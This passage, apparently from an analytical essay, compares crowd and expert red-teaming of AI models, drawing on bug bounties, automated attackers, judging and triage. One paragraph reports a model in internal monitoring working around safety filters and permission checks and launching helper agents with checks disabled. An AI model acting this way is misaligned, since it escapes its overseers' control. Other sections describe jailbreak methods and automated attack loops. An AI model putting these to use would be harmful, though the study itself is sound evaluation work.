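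An organiser could fill in the other two cells by having the experts spend part of their time on the public version and giving some vetted crowd members the deeper access. Gray Swan's private arenas already admit vetted contestants, so they would be a natural place to try this.

### How long experts spend, and what they find

An individual expert may have more time than an individual member of a crowd, but a crowd can easily spend more hours in total. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes work by two outside testing firms on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and SC World reports the results of a public bug bounty on the earlier Fable 5.

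| Testers | Model | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to final report | Missing refusals behind the outer filters |
| Trajectory Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, more than 6,500 requests | 11 possible breaks, none of which Anthropic counted as a violation |
| 10a Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 manual and automated prompts | No usable harmful output |
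| Public bug bounty | Claude Fable 5 | About 1,000 hours, about 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, no universal one |

SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access, and had a week with the updated versions before its final report. Both periods are short for finding faults that nobody has identified yet. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and also hires crowdworkers through data-work companies for adversarial testing. A large developer may therefore use every kind of tester on the same family of models.

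The Trajectory Labs result shows how far skilled testers and a judge can disagree. The testers had to get the model to help reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. They reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic rejected all of them after reviewing the transcripts. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which the policy allows. In the other ten, according to Anthropic, each request was permissible by itself. Six of those ten produced no working attack, and in the other four the testers needed a second, weaker model to get one.

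Both sides have a reasonable case. Anthropic applied its rule to what Fable 5.1 wrote, while the testers considered what someone could do with the results. The meal planner's increasingly small dinners raise the same problem, because each menu looks fine on its own but the series doesn't. Anthropic also expects that weaker models would achieve about as much unaided. Giving those models the same four tasks would test this.

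Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, since it wrote the policy, sells the model and judged the dispute. But it published enough about the rejected reports for readers to see what the disagreement was, which it would have hidden by saying only that experts had found no violations.

Some faults are too rare for a small team to find reliably. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored replies. If a fault appears once in 10,000 replies, a team that sends 6,500 requests has slightly less than an even chance of seeing it.

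Serious problems can also emerge after testing finds almost nothing. The bounty on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak, but a jailbreak technique later prompted US export controls on the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks this technique more than 99 percent of the time. In September, Anthropic maintained that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, so a technique can evidently lead to export controls without reaching the top of Anthropic's severity scale. That scale considers how much a technique helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to obtain.

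### Whether experts agree with each other

Little has been published on how often expert red-teamers agree about violations. Better data exist on how often experts agree when labeling texts, a task that resembles the judging stage of red-teaming.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from subject specialists, crowdworkers, AI models and the researchers' own coders, who were careful readers without specialist knowledge. The specialists agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on texts where different AI models mostly agreed, and 60 percent of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

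If the question were a simple yes or no, with both answers equally common, sixty percent agreement on the harder texts would give a kappa of only 0.20, compared with 0.86 on the easier ones. The specialists were probably as competent on both, so the fall in agreement comes mostly from the texts.

The careful non-experts agreed with each other about as often as the specialists did on the easier texts, and their agreement fell similarly on the harder ones. Crowdworkers agreed less on the easier texts, and their agreement didn't fall comparably on the harder ones. If they had been struggling with hard cases, their agreement should have dropped as the cases got harder. It was low throughout, which suggests that they were often careless. An organiser with unreliable crowd judges might therefore get a large improvement by paying people to read slowly, without hiring specialists.

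Disagreements among experts also affect how researchers should assess a crowd. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, including two senior communications professors, each made 1,050 judgements about conversations. They mostly agreed, but their disagreements were frequent and reasonable enough that the researchers warn against treating expert labels as the truth.

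The researchers instead used the median of the three expert ratings as a reference, and compared how closely the crowd agreed with it to how closely the experts agreed with each other. This would work well for red-teaming. Suppose two dietitians agree on 80 percent of the meal planner's borderline menus, and a crowd's majority verdict agrees with each dietitian on 78 percent. The crowd then agrees with each dietitian almost as often as the other dietitian does, even though 78 percent looks mediocre on its own.

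### Who chooses the experts

A team can agree because its members have similar backgrounds. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had probably influenced how they probed the model and interpreted the risks. The experts tended to have advanced education or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. A different panel might have found different faults in the same model.

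The 17 practitioners whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China were also a narrow group. They were aged 20 to 35, with an average age of 26, and only two were women. People like this could be excellent at breaking a model, but they may not think to test its advice to a seventy-year-old on a kidney diet. The interviewees helped recruit one another, so the sample may be less varied than the profession.

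Ren and colleagues found that employers can weaken testing as well. They describe resistance and inertia within organisations, vulnerable red-teamers being marginalised, and subtle risks to vulnerable users that go unnoticed until after release. For example, an expert who notices that an AI meal planner confuses elderly users has to persuade a manager to test for it. A volunteer can post the same observation online but may have no way of getting the problem fixed.

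*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) summarises the lessons Microsoft drew from expert red-teaming of 100 AI products. Microsoft concluded that automation increased coverage, people remained essential, and red-teaming was very different from running benchmarks. These lessons deserve some weight because they come from so many products. But they are one team's reflections on its own work, and a team can't easily tell from its own records what a different group would have found.

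### Comparisons between crowds and experts

Published comparisons between crowds and experts that meet the conditions for a fair test appear to be very rare. Three partial ones each change several things at once:

| Comparison | Same model? | Same task? | Same judges? | Same effort? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, 2024: invited specialists and online participants | Yes | Mostly, but in a different mix of languages | No, because the mix of countries changed | No, half a day against 12 days |
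| Anthropic, 2022: company staff and crowdworkers | Yes | Only loosely | No | Unknown |
| Claude Fable, 2026: hired testers and public bounty | No, versions 5.1 and 5 | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No, 74 hours against 1,000 |

Singapore's two groups had almost identical acceptance rates for their bias reports. In Anthropic's study, staff found a type of attack that the crowd had missed. These results are compatible, because a crowd probably includes many people who can recognise a stereotype about their own country and few who know how a company trained its chatbot.

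The Claude comparison is compatible with the experts being worse than the public, equally good or far better, because the hired team had much less time. The public found two jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, while the Trajectory Labs team worked for 74 hours and found none that Anthropic accepted. At the public's rate, a team would find an average of about 0.15 jailbreaks in 74 hours. Even if the hired testers had been 20 times as productive per hour as the public, they would still have had about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

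Clean comparisons may be lacking partly because they require so many experts. Suppose 20 percent of the crowd and 40 percent of the experts can break a given model within an hour. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 80 people in each group. Extra attempts by the same people would help only a little. It is easy to find 80 members of the public, but 80 biosecurity specialists who also know how to attack AI systems would be very expensive to hire, if that many are available.

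A smaller trial could still be useful if the real difference is large. With success rates of 10 and 60 percent, about a dozen people per group would be enough. An organiser could also test whether the gap between volunteers and experts is easy to close. Ren and colleagues cite research by Dominique and others in which prompt templates helped outsiders red-team more effectively. If volunteers performed nearly as well as experts after an hour with a set of templates, recruiting specialists for that task would be hard to justify.

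### What labelling studies add

Research on labelling harmful text compares experts and crowdworkers more closely as judges than as attackers, because in several studies both groups labelled the same items. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited online labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 88.3 percent of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3 percent of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

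On average, the crowd's members agreed with the expert more than with each other, with a kappa of 0.65 between the expert and individual members and 0.47 between pairs of members. We would expect this if each member makes a fair number of random mistakes and the expert makes few.

Suppose every comment has a right answer, each crowdworker gets it 80 percent of the time, and the expert gets it 95 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two crowdworkers will agree on 68 percent of comments (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while the expert and a crowdworker will agree on 77 percent. A majority of three crowdworkers will be right about 90 percent of the time, because at least two of them have to be wrong for the majority to be wrong. The expert will agree with that majority on about 86 percent of comments, which is close to what the study found.

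*Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) describes the same pattern in a comparison of experts, crowdworkers and ChatGPT. The researchers caution that majority voting smooths out individual differences, so the crowd's verdict looks closer to the experts' than a typical member's would. An organiser benefits from this only by collecting several verdicts on each reply. In a contest where one volunteer judges each submission, the individual's accuracy matters instead.

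Voting also can't correct a mistake that most people share. In Google's STAR exercise, people outside a targeted group found hate speech less often than members of the group did. If the outsiders are overlooking the same insults, asking ten of them gives the same wrong answer and makes it look more certain. In the German study, pairs of crowdworkers agreed on over 90 percent of comments about clear-cut topics but only 56 to 69 percent of comments about contested ones. The study had only one expert, so we don't know whether two experts would have agreed more often on the contested comments.

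The labelling evidence supports using crowds as judges when the rule is clear and several people mark each reply. It is much less informative about crowds as attackers. Voting can cancel out individual judges' mistakes, so the result depends on the typical judge, but attacks are not combined by vote, so a crowd's success at attacking depends on its best members.

### What software bug bounties add

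Bug bounties in ordinary software are a better analogy for attacking AI models. A researcher who reports a web browser flaw normally includes steps that the company's engineers can follow to reproduce it. This also works for AI faults that have a clear test, such as leaking a password, although the model may not fail every time.

It carries over poorly to the rest. An engineer can confirm a browser crash without relying on opinion, but has to judge whether a borderline reply about a regional university is a flaw. Fixing ordinary software also usually means changing identifiable lines of code, while retraining a model to refuse one prompt may leave the underlying fault in place. Two reports that look like duplicates may therefore be worth paying for separately.

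Bounties for both kinds of product are also limited as evidence because they reward successes. The company hears from people who found something but often learns little about those who looked and gave up. The Fable 5 bounty is more informative than most because it came with estimates of the number of attempts and hours spent. Without those estimates, two jailbreaks could have meant that a thousand hours of attacks had mostly failed or that only three people had tried.

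### Automated attackers

Developers now also use AI models to attack other AI models. In Anthropic's internal version, the attacker has up to 400 messages to make the target carry out a forbidden computer task. When the target blocks a request, the attacker can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program checks whether the target has completed the task.

SC World reports that this kind of attack succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent of the time against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The method is good for comparing models because a developer can run the same attacker against each one and repeat the test the next day.

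The automated attacker's success rate is not directly comparable with the public bounty's. The attacker succeeded in 5.4 percent of its runs against Fable 5, while the bounty produced two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, or 0.002 percent, which is 2,700 times lower. But one automated run can include up to 400 messages. If every run used all 400, the attacker succeeded about once per 7,400 messages, compared with one jailbreak per 50,000 attempts for the public, which reduces the gap to about sevenfold. The attacker's tasks were also mostly simple, by Anthropic's own account, and a single jailbreak from the bounty might work many times. These differences could explain the rest of the gap.

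*The Attacker Moves Second* warns in an appendix that the average human attempt in an open contest is a poor guide to what people can do, because these contests attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Suppose 5 percent of attempts come from skilled entrants who succeed 10 percent of the time, and the rest come from entrants who succeed 0.1 percent of the time. A program that succeeds 2 percent of the time would beat the overall average of about 0.6 percent but succeed only a fifth as often as the skilled entrants. The appendix adds that success per attempt can also understate an automated attacker's performance, since it may make orders of magnitude more attempts and still take less time or find more breaks in total.

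*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a closer comparison, between automated and manual attempts on the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, especially where the attacker had to search systematically or match patterns. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning or a new approach. But if the users who automated their attacks were also stronger programmers, some of the advantage came from their skill rather than from automation.

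Automated attackers do best at the routine part of the work, and people keep some advantage in invention. This division fits the claim attributed to Benkler, except that machines take the place of the volunteers. People's advantage may not last, because both kinds of attacker can now find universal jailbreaks, the most valuable type of result. OpenAI reports that intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to strengthen the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 model. Human experts had found one for the earlier GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

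The two aren't fully separate either, because Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned partly from techniques that people had used in the company's public Arena. In its test of Fable 5.1, Shade got useful information on 2 of the 100 questions that had both legitimate and harmful uses, and on none of the 100 that were plainly harmful. If a later version of Shade outperforms the crowd, that will be partly because of methods the crowd invented. If a developer stopped running contests, its automated attackers might gradually run short of new techniques to learn from.

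Automation is plainly better at repetition, and few people would want to retry thousands of old attacks after every update. According to its safety documentation, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. In one set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. However, a high score on known attacks is less informative about new ones, because the developer has had a chance to train against the known attacks.

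An automated attacker also needs a way to check whether its attacks succeeded. Anthropic's uses a program to check each task, but nobody can write a similar program for the Korean stereotypes, or for an advice column that is slightly too encouraging about skipping meals. An AI model can judge such replies, but the 2026 labelling study suggests that AI models disagree with each other on much the same texts that divide human experts. Automation therefore competes most directly with crowds at attacking a clearly stated rule, which is the work crowds do most dependably. It competes less with experts when their job is to decide what the rule should be.

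*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers instead of replacing them. The researchers compare red-teaming to content moderation, where companies also automated work that exposes people to harmful material. They want automation to protect testers' well-being while still letting them develop their skills. The second aim may be difficult to achieve, because beginners learn by trying easy attacks, and companies will automate those first. If Fredrikson is right that few people can still attack the newest agents, companies that automate all the easy work may later struggle to find people for the harder work.

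## How reports are checked, merged and repeated

Some of the reports a contest or bounty produces are wrong, some repeat each other, and some describe a one-off bad reply. Benkler uses the term "integration" for turning such contributions into a usable product, and in the 2002 version of *Coase's Penguin* he treats it as a central limit on what peer production can achieve. He lists four ways to control quality at this stage: senior reviewers can decide, as in Linux; participants can rate each other's work; everyone can follow a shared norm, such as Wikipedia's commitment to objectivity; or a computer can average repeated contributions, as with the Mars craters.

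Red-team reports usually need more than one of these methods, because each stage calls for different knowledge:

| Stage | Who can do it | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | A web form, with a person for unclear cases | Reports lack details or go to the wrong place |
| Removing duplicates | A machine suggests matches, and someone who knows the system confirms them | Two faults with the same symptom become one |
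| Re-running the prompt | A machine | The rerun uses a different version or setting |
| Adjudication | A crowd for clear rules, people with relevant knowledge for the rest | Judges share a blind spot or have a stake in the verdict |
| Grouping failures into a systematic fault | Testers show the pattern, and the developer looks for the cause | Hand-picked failures look like a pattern |
| Fixing and retesting | The developer fixes, and machines and testers retest | The fix covers only the reported prompts |

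### The 2024 OLMo event

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and wrote 200 reports over two days. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases.

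The panel counted a behaviour as a flaw if it was unexpected and fell outside the model's documented purpose and scope. Under this definition, a model with no documented claims could have no flaws, so the organisers wrote new documentation for the event that deliberately overstated what OLMo could do. Participants had to show that the behaviour mattered, that their evidence supported their claim, and that the behaviour contradicted the documentation.

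For the main prizes they also had to show a pattern. One menu with peanut sauce would not have been enough to prove a fault in the meal planner. They could have run forty conversations that varied the allergy, cuisine and chat length. If most of the failures had come in the long chats, that would have supported a claim that the planner stops accounting for allergies as a chat goes on.

### Intake and the flood of AI-written reports

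Many reporting forms omit information that developers need. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, with forms of 7 to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the product the person used to reach it, and the person's location. Of these, most forms have a field only for the model's name. If a developer reruns a test and can't reproduce the flaw, it is hard to tell why without knowing the version.

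Intake can also fail because too many reports arrive. Software projects have had this problem since people began using AI to write bug reports in bulk. The most detailed record comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5 percent described real vulnerabilities.

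Stenberg tried to filter the reports by requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. According to the software news site LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He shamed them publicly too, which helped only a little. Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

Other programmes had similar trouble. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most of them were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the Internet Bug Bounty, which used pooled donations to pay for flaws found in open-source software, paused submissions while it reconsidered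 its incentives. The Node.js project, which had relied on this money, stopped paying rewards but still assesses reports.

The quality of curl's reports then recovered. Curl began taking reports through HackerOne again in March, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, says about 15 to 16 percent of reports were confirmed and describes this as a return to the earlier level. Even a software bounty that works well may reject about five reports in six.

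Even as the reports improved, they took more of the maintainers' time. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *26th May 2026* (2026). In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that each report takes two to eight hours of work. At four hours each, the two reports a week that curl averaged in early 2025 would take 8 hours, and seven a week would take 28. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so they could rest.

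Google's experience suggests that better AI models don't fully explain curl's recovery. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed Google's reviewers. People reporting to Google and to curl had access to the same models. But Google was offering rewards and curl had ended its bounty, which may account for some of the difference.

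McGregor and colleagues recommend filtering submissions by the reporter's track record, as Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. This would save work, but it could also exclude the people an open call is meant to reach, such as a dietitian who notices one dangerous pattern in an AI meal planner but has no record on a hacking platform. Organisers of AI tests could instead re-run each submitted prompt automatically before a person reads the report.

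### Removing duplicates

Suppose two testers report that the meal planner suggested a dish with peanut sauce to someone with a peanut allergy. In one conversation, the planner may have lost track of the allergy. In the other, it may have kept track of the allergy but failed to identify peanuts as an ingredient. A program that compares the wording of the replies would probably merge the two reports, although the faults need different fixes. Asking the planner for the dish's ingredients in a new conversation would help tell the faults apart.

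Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a method can inflate its count of discoveries by producing many variants of one jailbreak. Their automated attacker therefore has to keep its prompts diverse and cover several categories of threat.

Testers can do some of this work themselves if they can see what others have reported. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public list of successful reports, which would also show newcomers what a good report looks like. But testers may then converge on the listed ideas, as participants did in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment when they could see each other's solutions.

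Organisers should also keep duplicate reports after merging them. If ten people report the same fault and the organiser keeps only the first report, a message missing from that transcript could make the rerun fail and lead the organiser to dismiss the fault.

### Re-running the prompt

Reruns show whether a failure recurs, but a tester can still mislead the organiser about how often it does. Someone who tries a prompt 100 times and gets five bad replies could submit only those five, and the model would seem to fail every time. At the OLMo event, the software recorded every prompt and reply, so the panel could see any that a tester left out. Spot checks of the data showed that several submissions contained evidence that contradicted their arguments.

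In software, the equivalent of a prompt to re-run is a reproducer, a script or set of steps that triggers the bug. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, found that maintainers reject 23.53 percent of AI-generated reproducers and 5.14 percent of others. Reproducers used to take work to write, so maintainers could treat one as a sign that the reporter was serious. AI has made them easy to produce, and maintainers now have to run them to learn anything from them.

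A reproducible problem may still not be a vulnerability. In November 2026 Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 were real problems, but only 5 of those counted as vulnerabilities and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs at all. The last report was backwards, since its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. Curl had recently raised its threshold for a vulnerability, which partly explains why only 5 qualified.

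The scanner's reports therefore described the program's behaviour correctly 91 percent of the time, but correctly identified a vulnerability 11 percent of the time. In red-teaming, a similar gap is likely between how many replies recur and how many break a rule.

### Adjudication by a vendor panel

The OLMo panel reviewed reports in stages, starting with checks that took little effort and fully reviewing only the reports that passed them. Most reports went back to the participant at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common reason for rejection was that the report gave one new example of a known failure.

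Some of the remaining decisions were hard because whether a reply was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or country. A picture of a religious figure, for example, may be illegal in one place and celebrated in another. Panel members looked up whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and they had legal experts nearby. They probably coped partly because the participants were mostly hackers with similar interests. McGregor and colleagues advise developers to consider forbidding any use for which they can't judge reports. By this rule, a company with no access to a dietitian should consider not offering meal plans for kidney patients.

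The panel also had a conflict of interest, because it included people responsible for the model's safety programme. Paying bounties and adding volunteers to speak for participants reduced the problem, but the developer's side still decided what counted. An outside panel would be more independent, though it might take longer to understand the system.

Unclear documentation causes disputes in software too. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* noted that several recent reports to curl had really been about unclear documentation. He confirmed one of the seven reports that curl received that week.

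A machine can sort reports before people judge them, but it makes mistakes. Wei and colleagues' detector of bad replies was 89 percent accurate. If a similar detector missed 11 percent of real violations, reviewers who read only what it flagged would never see those reports. They could check for such misses by reading a random sample of the reports the detector didn't flag.

### Volunteers who rate the raters

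Slashdot, a technology news site, spread the work of judging comments across its users. Benkler describes the system as it worked in 2002. Paid editors chose the stories, and users posted comments beneath them, often hundreds to a story. Software picked moderators from regular, logged-in users who were willing to moderate, had used the site for some time, and had positive "karma", a score based mainly on how others had rated their comments.

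Each moderator had three days to use five points, too few for any one moderator to do much damage. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one on a scale from −1 to 5, and the moderator also chose a label, such as "informative" or "flamebait". Readers set their own threshold and saw only comments that reached it.

Other volunteers then checked the moderators' decisions, a process Slashdot called meta-moderation. Anyone whose account was among the oldest 90 percent could review ten randomly chosen moderation decisions and mark each one fair, unfair or neither. Unfair marks lowered a moderator's karma, and moderators whose karma fell far enough could no longer moderate.

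With a few changes, a crowd could probably use this method to judge clear-cut AI failures, such as a film guide's spoilers or a chatbot's wrong sums. Slashdot's moderators chose which comments to rate. In a contest, that would let entrants support their friends or vote down their rivals, so the organiser should assign reports at random. Slashdot also made moderators pick a single label, even for a comment that was both funny and off topic. Judges of AI failures should instead rate separately whether the reply broke the rule and how much harm it could do.

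Checking the judges also takes more reviews than one might expect. Suppose one moderator is right 90 percent of the time, another is right 60 percent of the time, and the volunteers who review them are right 80 percent of the time. On average, the volunteers will mark 74 percent of the better moderator's decisions "fair" and 56 percent of the worse one's. After ten reviews each, the worse moderator will have at least as many "fair" marks as the better one more than a quarter of the time, but after a hundred each, less than 1 percent of the time.

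Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. If only 30 percent of volunteers recognise a coded insult, a moderator who correctly flags it will receive mostly "unfair" marks and may eventually lose the right to moderate, so the system would remove its best judges of that harm. The STAR exercise matched judges to the subject before passing disputes to a third person. Such matching should help, as should mixing in some replies that people from the targeted group have already judged.

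Public judging is also unsuitable for a working method of getting dangerous instructions, because everyone who votes on it learns it. The software project curl has found a compromise. Since October 26, it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can comment on whether a problem is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The maintainers still decide, and they keep the most serious reports private. Stenberg says that over 90 percent of recent submissions could quickly be judged not serious enough to keep private. An AI developer could handle reports of spoilers and wrong sums in a similar way, though curl's arrangement is too new to show whether help from strangers reduces the workload.

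### From single failures to a systematic fault

The OLMo panel changed its prizes during the event because participants kept submitting single prompts. It began offering $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a demonstrated pattern. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, so the panel stopped paying the $50 prize for jailbreaks after the first day.

One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated by both the original standard and the later restriction. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, bringing his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples and limiting how many each person can claim.

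Testers can show that a pattern exists without knowing its cause. Many of the OLMo reports described the model failing to block harmful requests. While processing them, the panel found that WildGuard, the system's safety filter, had a more permissive setup than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. A guaranteed refusal would have been safer. Participants couldn't see this setup, so they couldn't know that many of their separate jailbreaks might have a common cause.

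McGregor and colleagues say the most valuable addition to the software would have been a way for participants to label each reply, for example as safe or unsafe. The panel could then have compared the claimed failure rate with the recorded conversations instead of working it out from free text.

### Fixing and retesting

Another OLMo participant, a policy researcher, showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The event's documentation implied that the model supported this use, and the panel responded by adding a statement that the model did not.

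This corrected the documentation, but the model could still give the same advice. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because many people who ask a chatbot about a tenancy dispute will never read its documentation. An organiser should report separately how many findings led to changes in the system and how many led only to changes in its documentation.

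When a developer changes the model, it may fix only the prompts in the report. It can guard against this by holding back half the evidence. If a tester submits 40 conversations about forgotten allergies, the engineers could work from 20 and never see the rest. If the meal planner then passes the first 20 but fails the hidden ones, the fault remains beyond the examples the engineers saw. The retest should also include users with no allergies, in case the planner now refuses to suggest peanuts to anyone.

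Crowds can also help check fixes. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces fixes, many researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes or for gaps in the repairs. He hopes that if curl handles minor vulnerabilities in public, researchers will do this before the release instead. But finding gaps is useful only if someone has time to close them, and 11 of the bugs from Anthropic's scan were still unfixed when he wrote about the scan.

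### What outside testers need

People who test a company's model without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper led by Shayne Longpre, proposed that companies voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect the researchers' accounts. The most important condition was that a company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed them to be.

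Progress has been slow. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection. A policy IBM (2025) published that month protects good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", a phrase that may not cover research on stereotypes or bad dietary advice. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. CyberScoop reports that it covers AI safety and unintended behaviour, and that it builds on the US Justice Department's earlier decision not to prosecute good-faith security researchers. The standard helps testers only if the company whose model they are testing adopts it.

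A protected tester still needs somewhere to send the report. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, and that only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several companies' models. Someone who finds such a flaw has to fill in a different form for each company.

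FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, produces one computer-readable report and, if the tester wishes, sends it to several developers and public databases. It requires 6 answers and allows up to 30, depending on the case. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, as another paper Longpre led in 2025 recommended. But for child sexual abuse material, the form directs people to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The designers consulted 49 experts, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

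The flood of software reports is a reason to be cautious about making submission easier. A mistaken report sent to ten companies may waste ten teams' time. But a common format should help those teams recognise duplicates and start reruns automatically, so easier submission could help or hurt overall.

### Whether expert triage makes it expert testing

Benkler's account suggests that crowdsourced red-teaming doesn't become expert testing just because specialists decide which of the crowd's reports count. He includes review by a hierarchy among the ways peer production can integrate contributions, and his examples are Linux and Apache. The small group that decides what enters Linux did not necessarily write it. The parallel with red-teaming is imperfect because a company running a bounty usually owns the result, and Benkler warns that contributors may lose motivation when whoever integrates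 their work also owns the result.

Triage by a panel mainly affects the accuracy of the published list, while coverage depends mainly on the crowd. The panel can remove false reports, but it can't add faults that nobody reported. If a crowd finds 30 of a model's 100 faults and the panel wrongly rejects 5, the final list covers 25, and even a panel that made no mistakes could list only 30.

The objection is therefore right about accuracy. A clean list of findings is not evidence that the crowd was dependable if experts rejected most of its submissions. The objection also partly holds when experts do more than filter. The OLMo panel coached the security engineer until his reports met its standard, so his later findings were partly the panel's work. Members of a crowd can also become specialists, as when Kennedy and colleagues recruited a specialist team from the top scorers of a public event.

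Whether triage is a good use of experts' time depends on how many hours of review it takes to find each real vulnerability. If each report takes four hours to review, curl's 5 percent confirmation rate in 2025 implies 80 hours per vulnerability, and the 15.5 percent rate in spring 2026 implies about 26. Experts who could find a comparable flaw in 50 hours of their own searching would have done better to search for flaws themselves in 2025 and to review reports in spring 2026.

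Searching isn't quick either. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, describes a week that a professional security engineer spent on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. That work produced 22 issues, and a week later the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. One week is too little to set a rate, and the maintainers also had to assess the 22 issues. An organiser of AI tests could compare reviewing with searching properly by recording the hours its panel spends on each report, then giving the same people an equal number of hours to attack the model.
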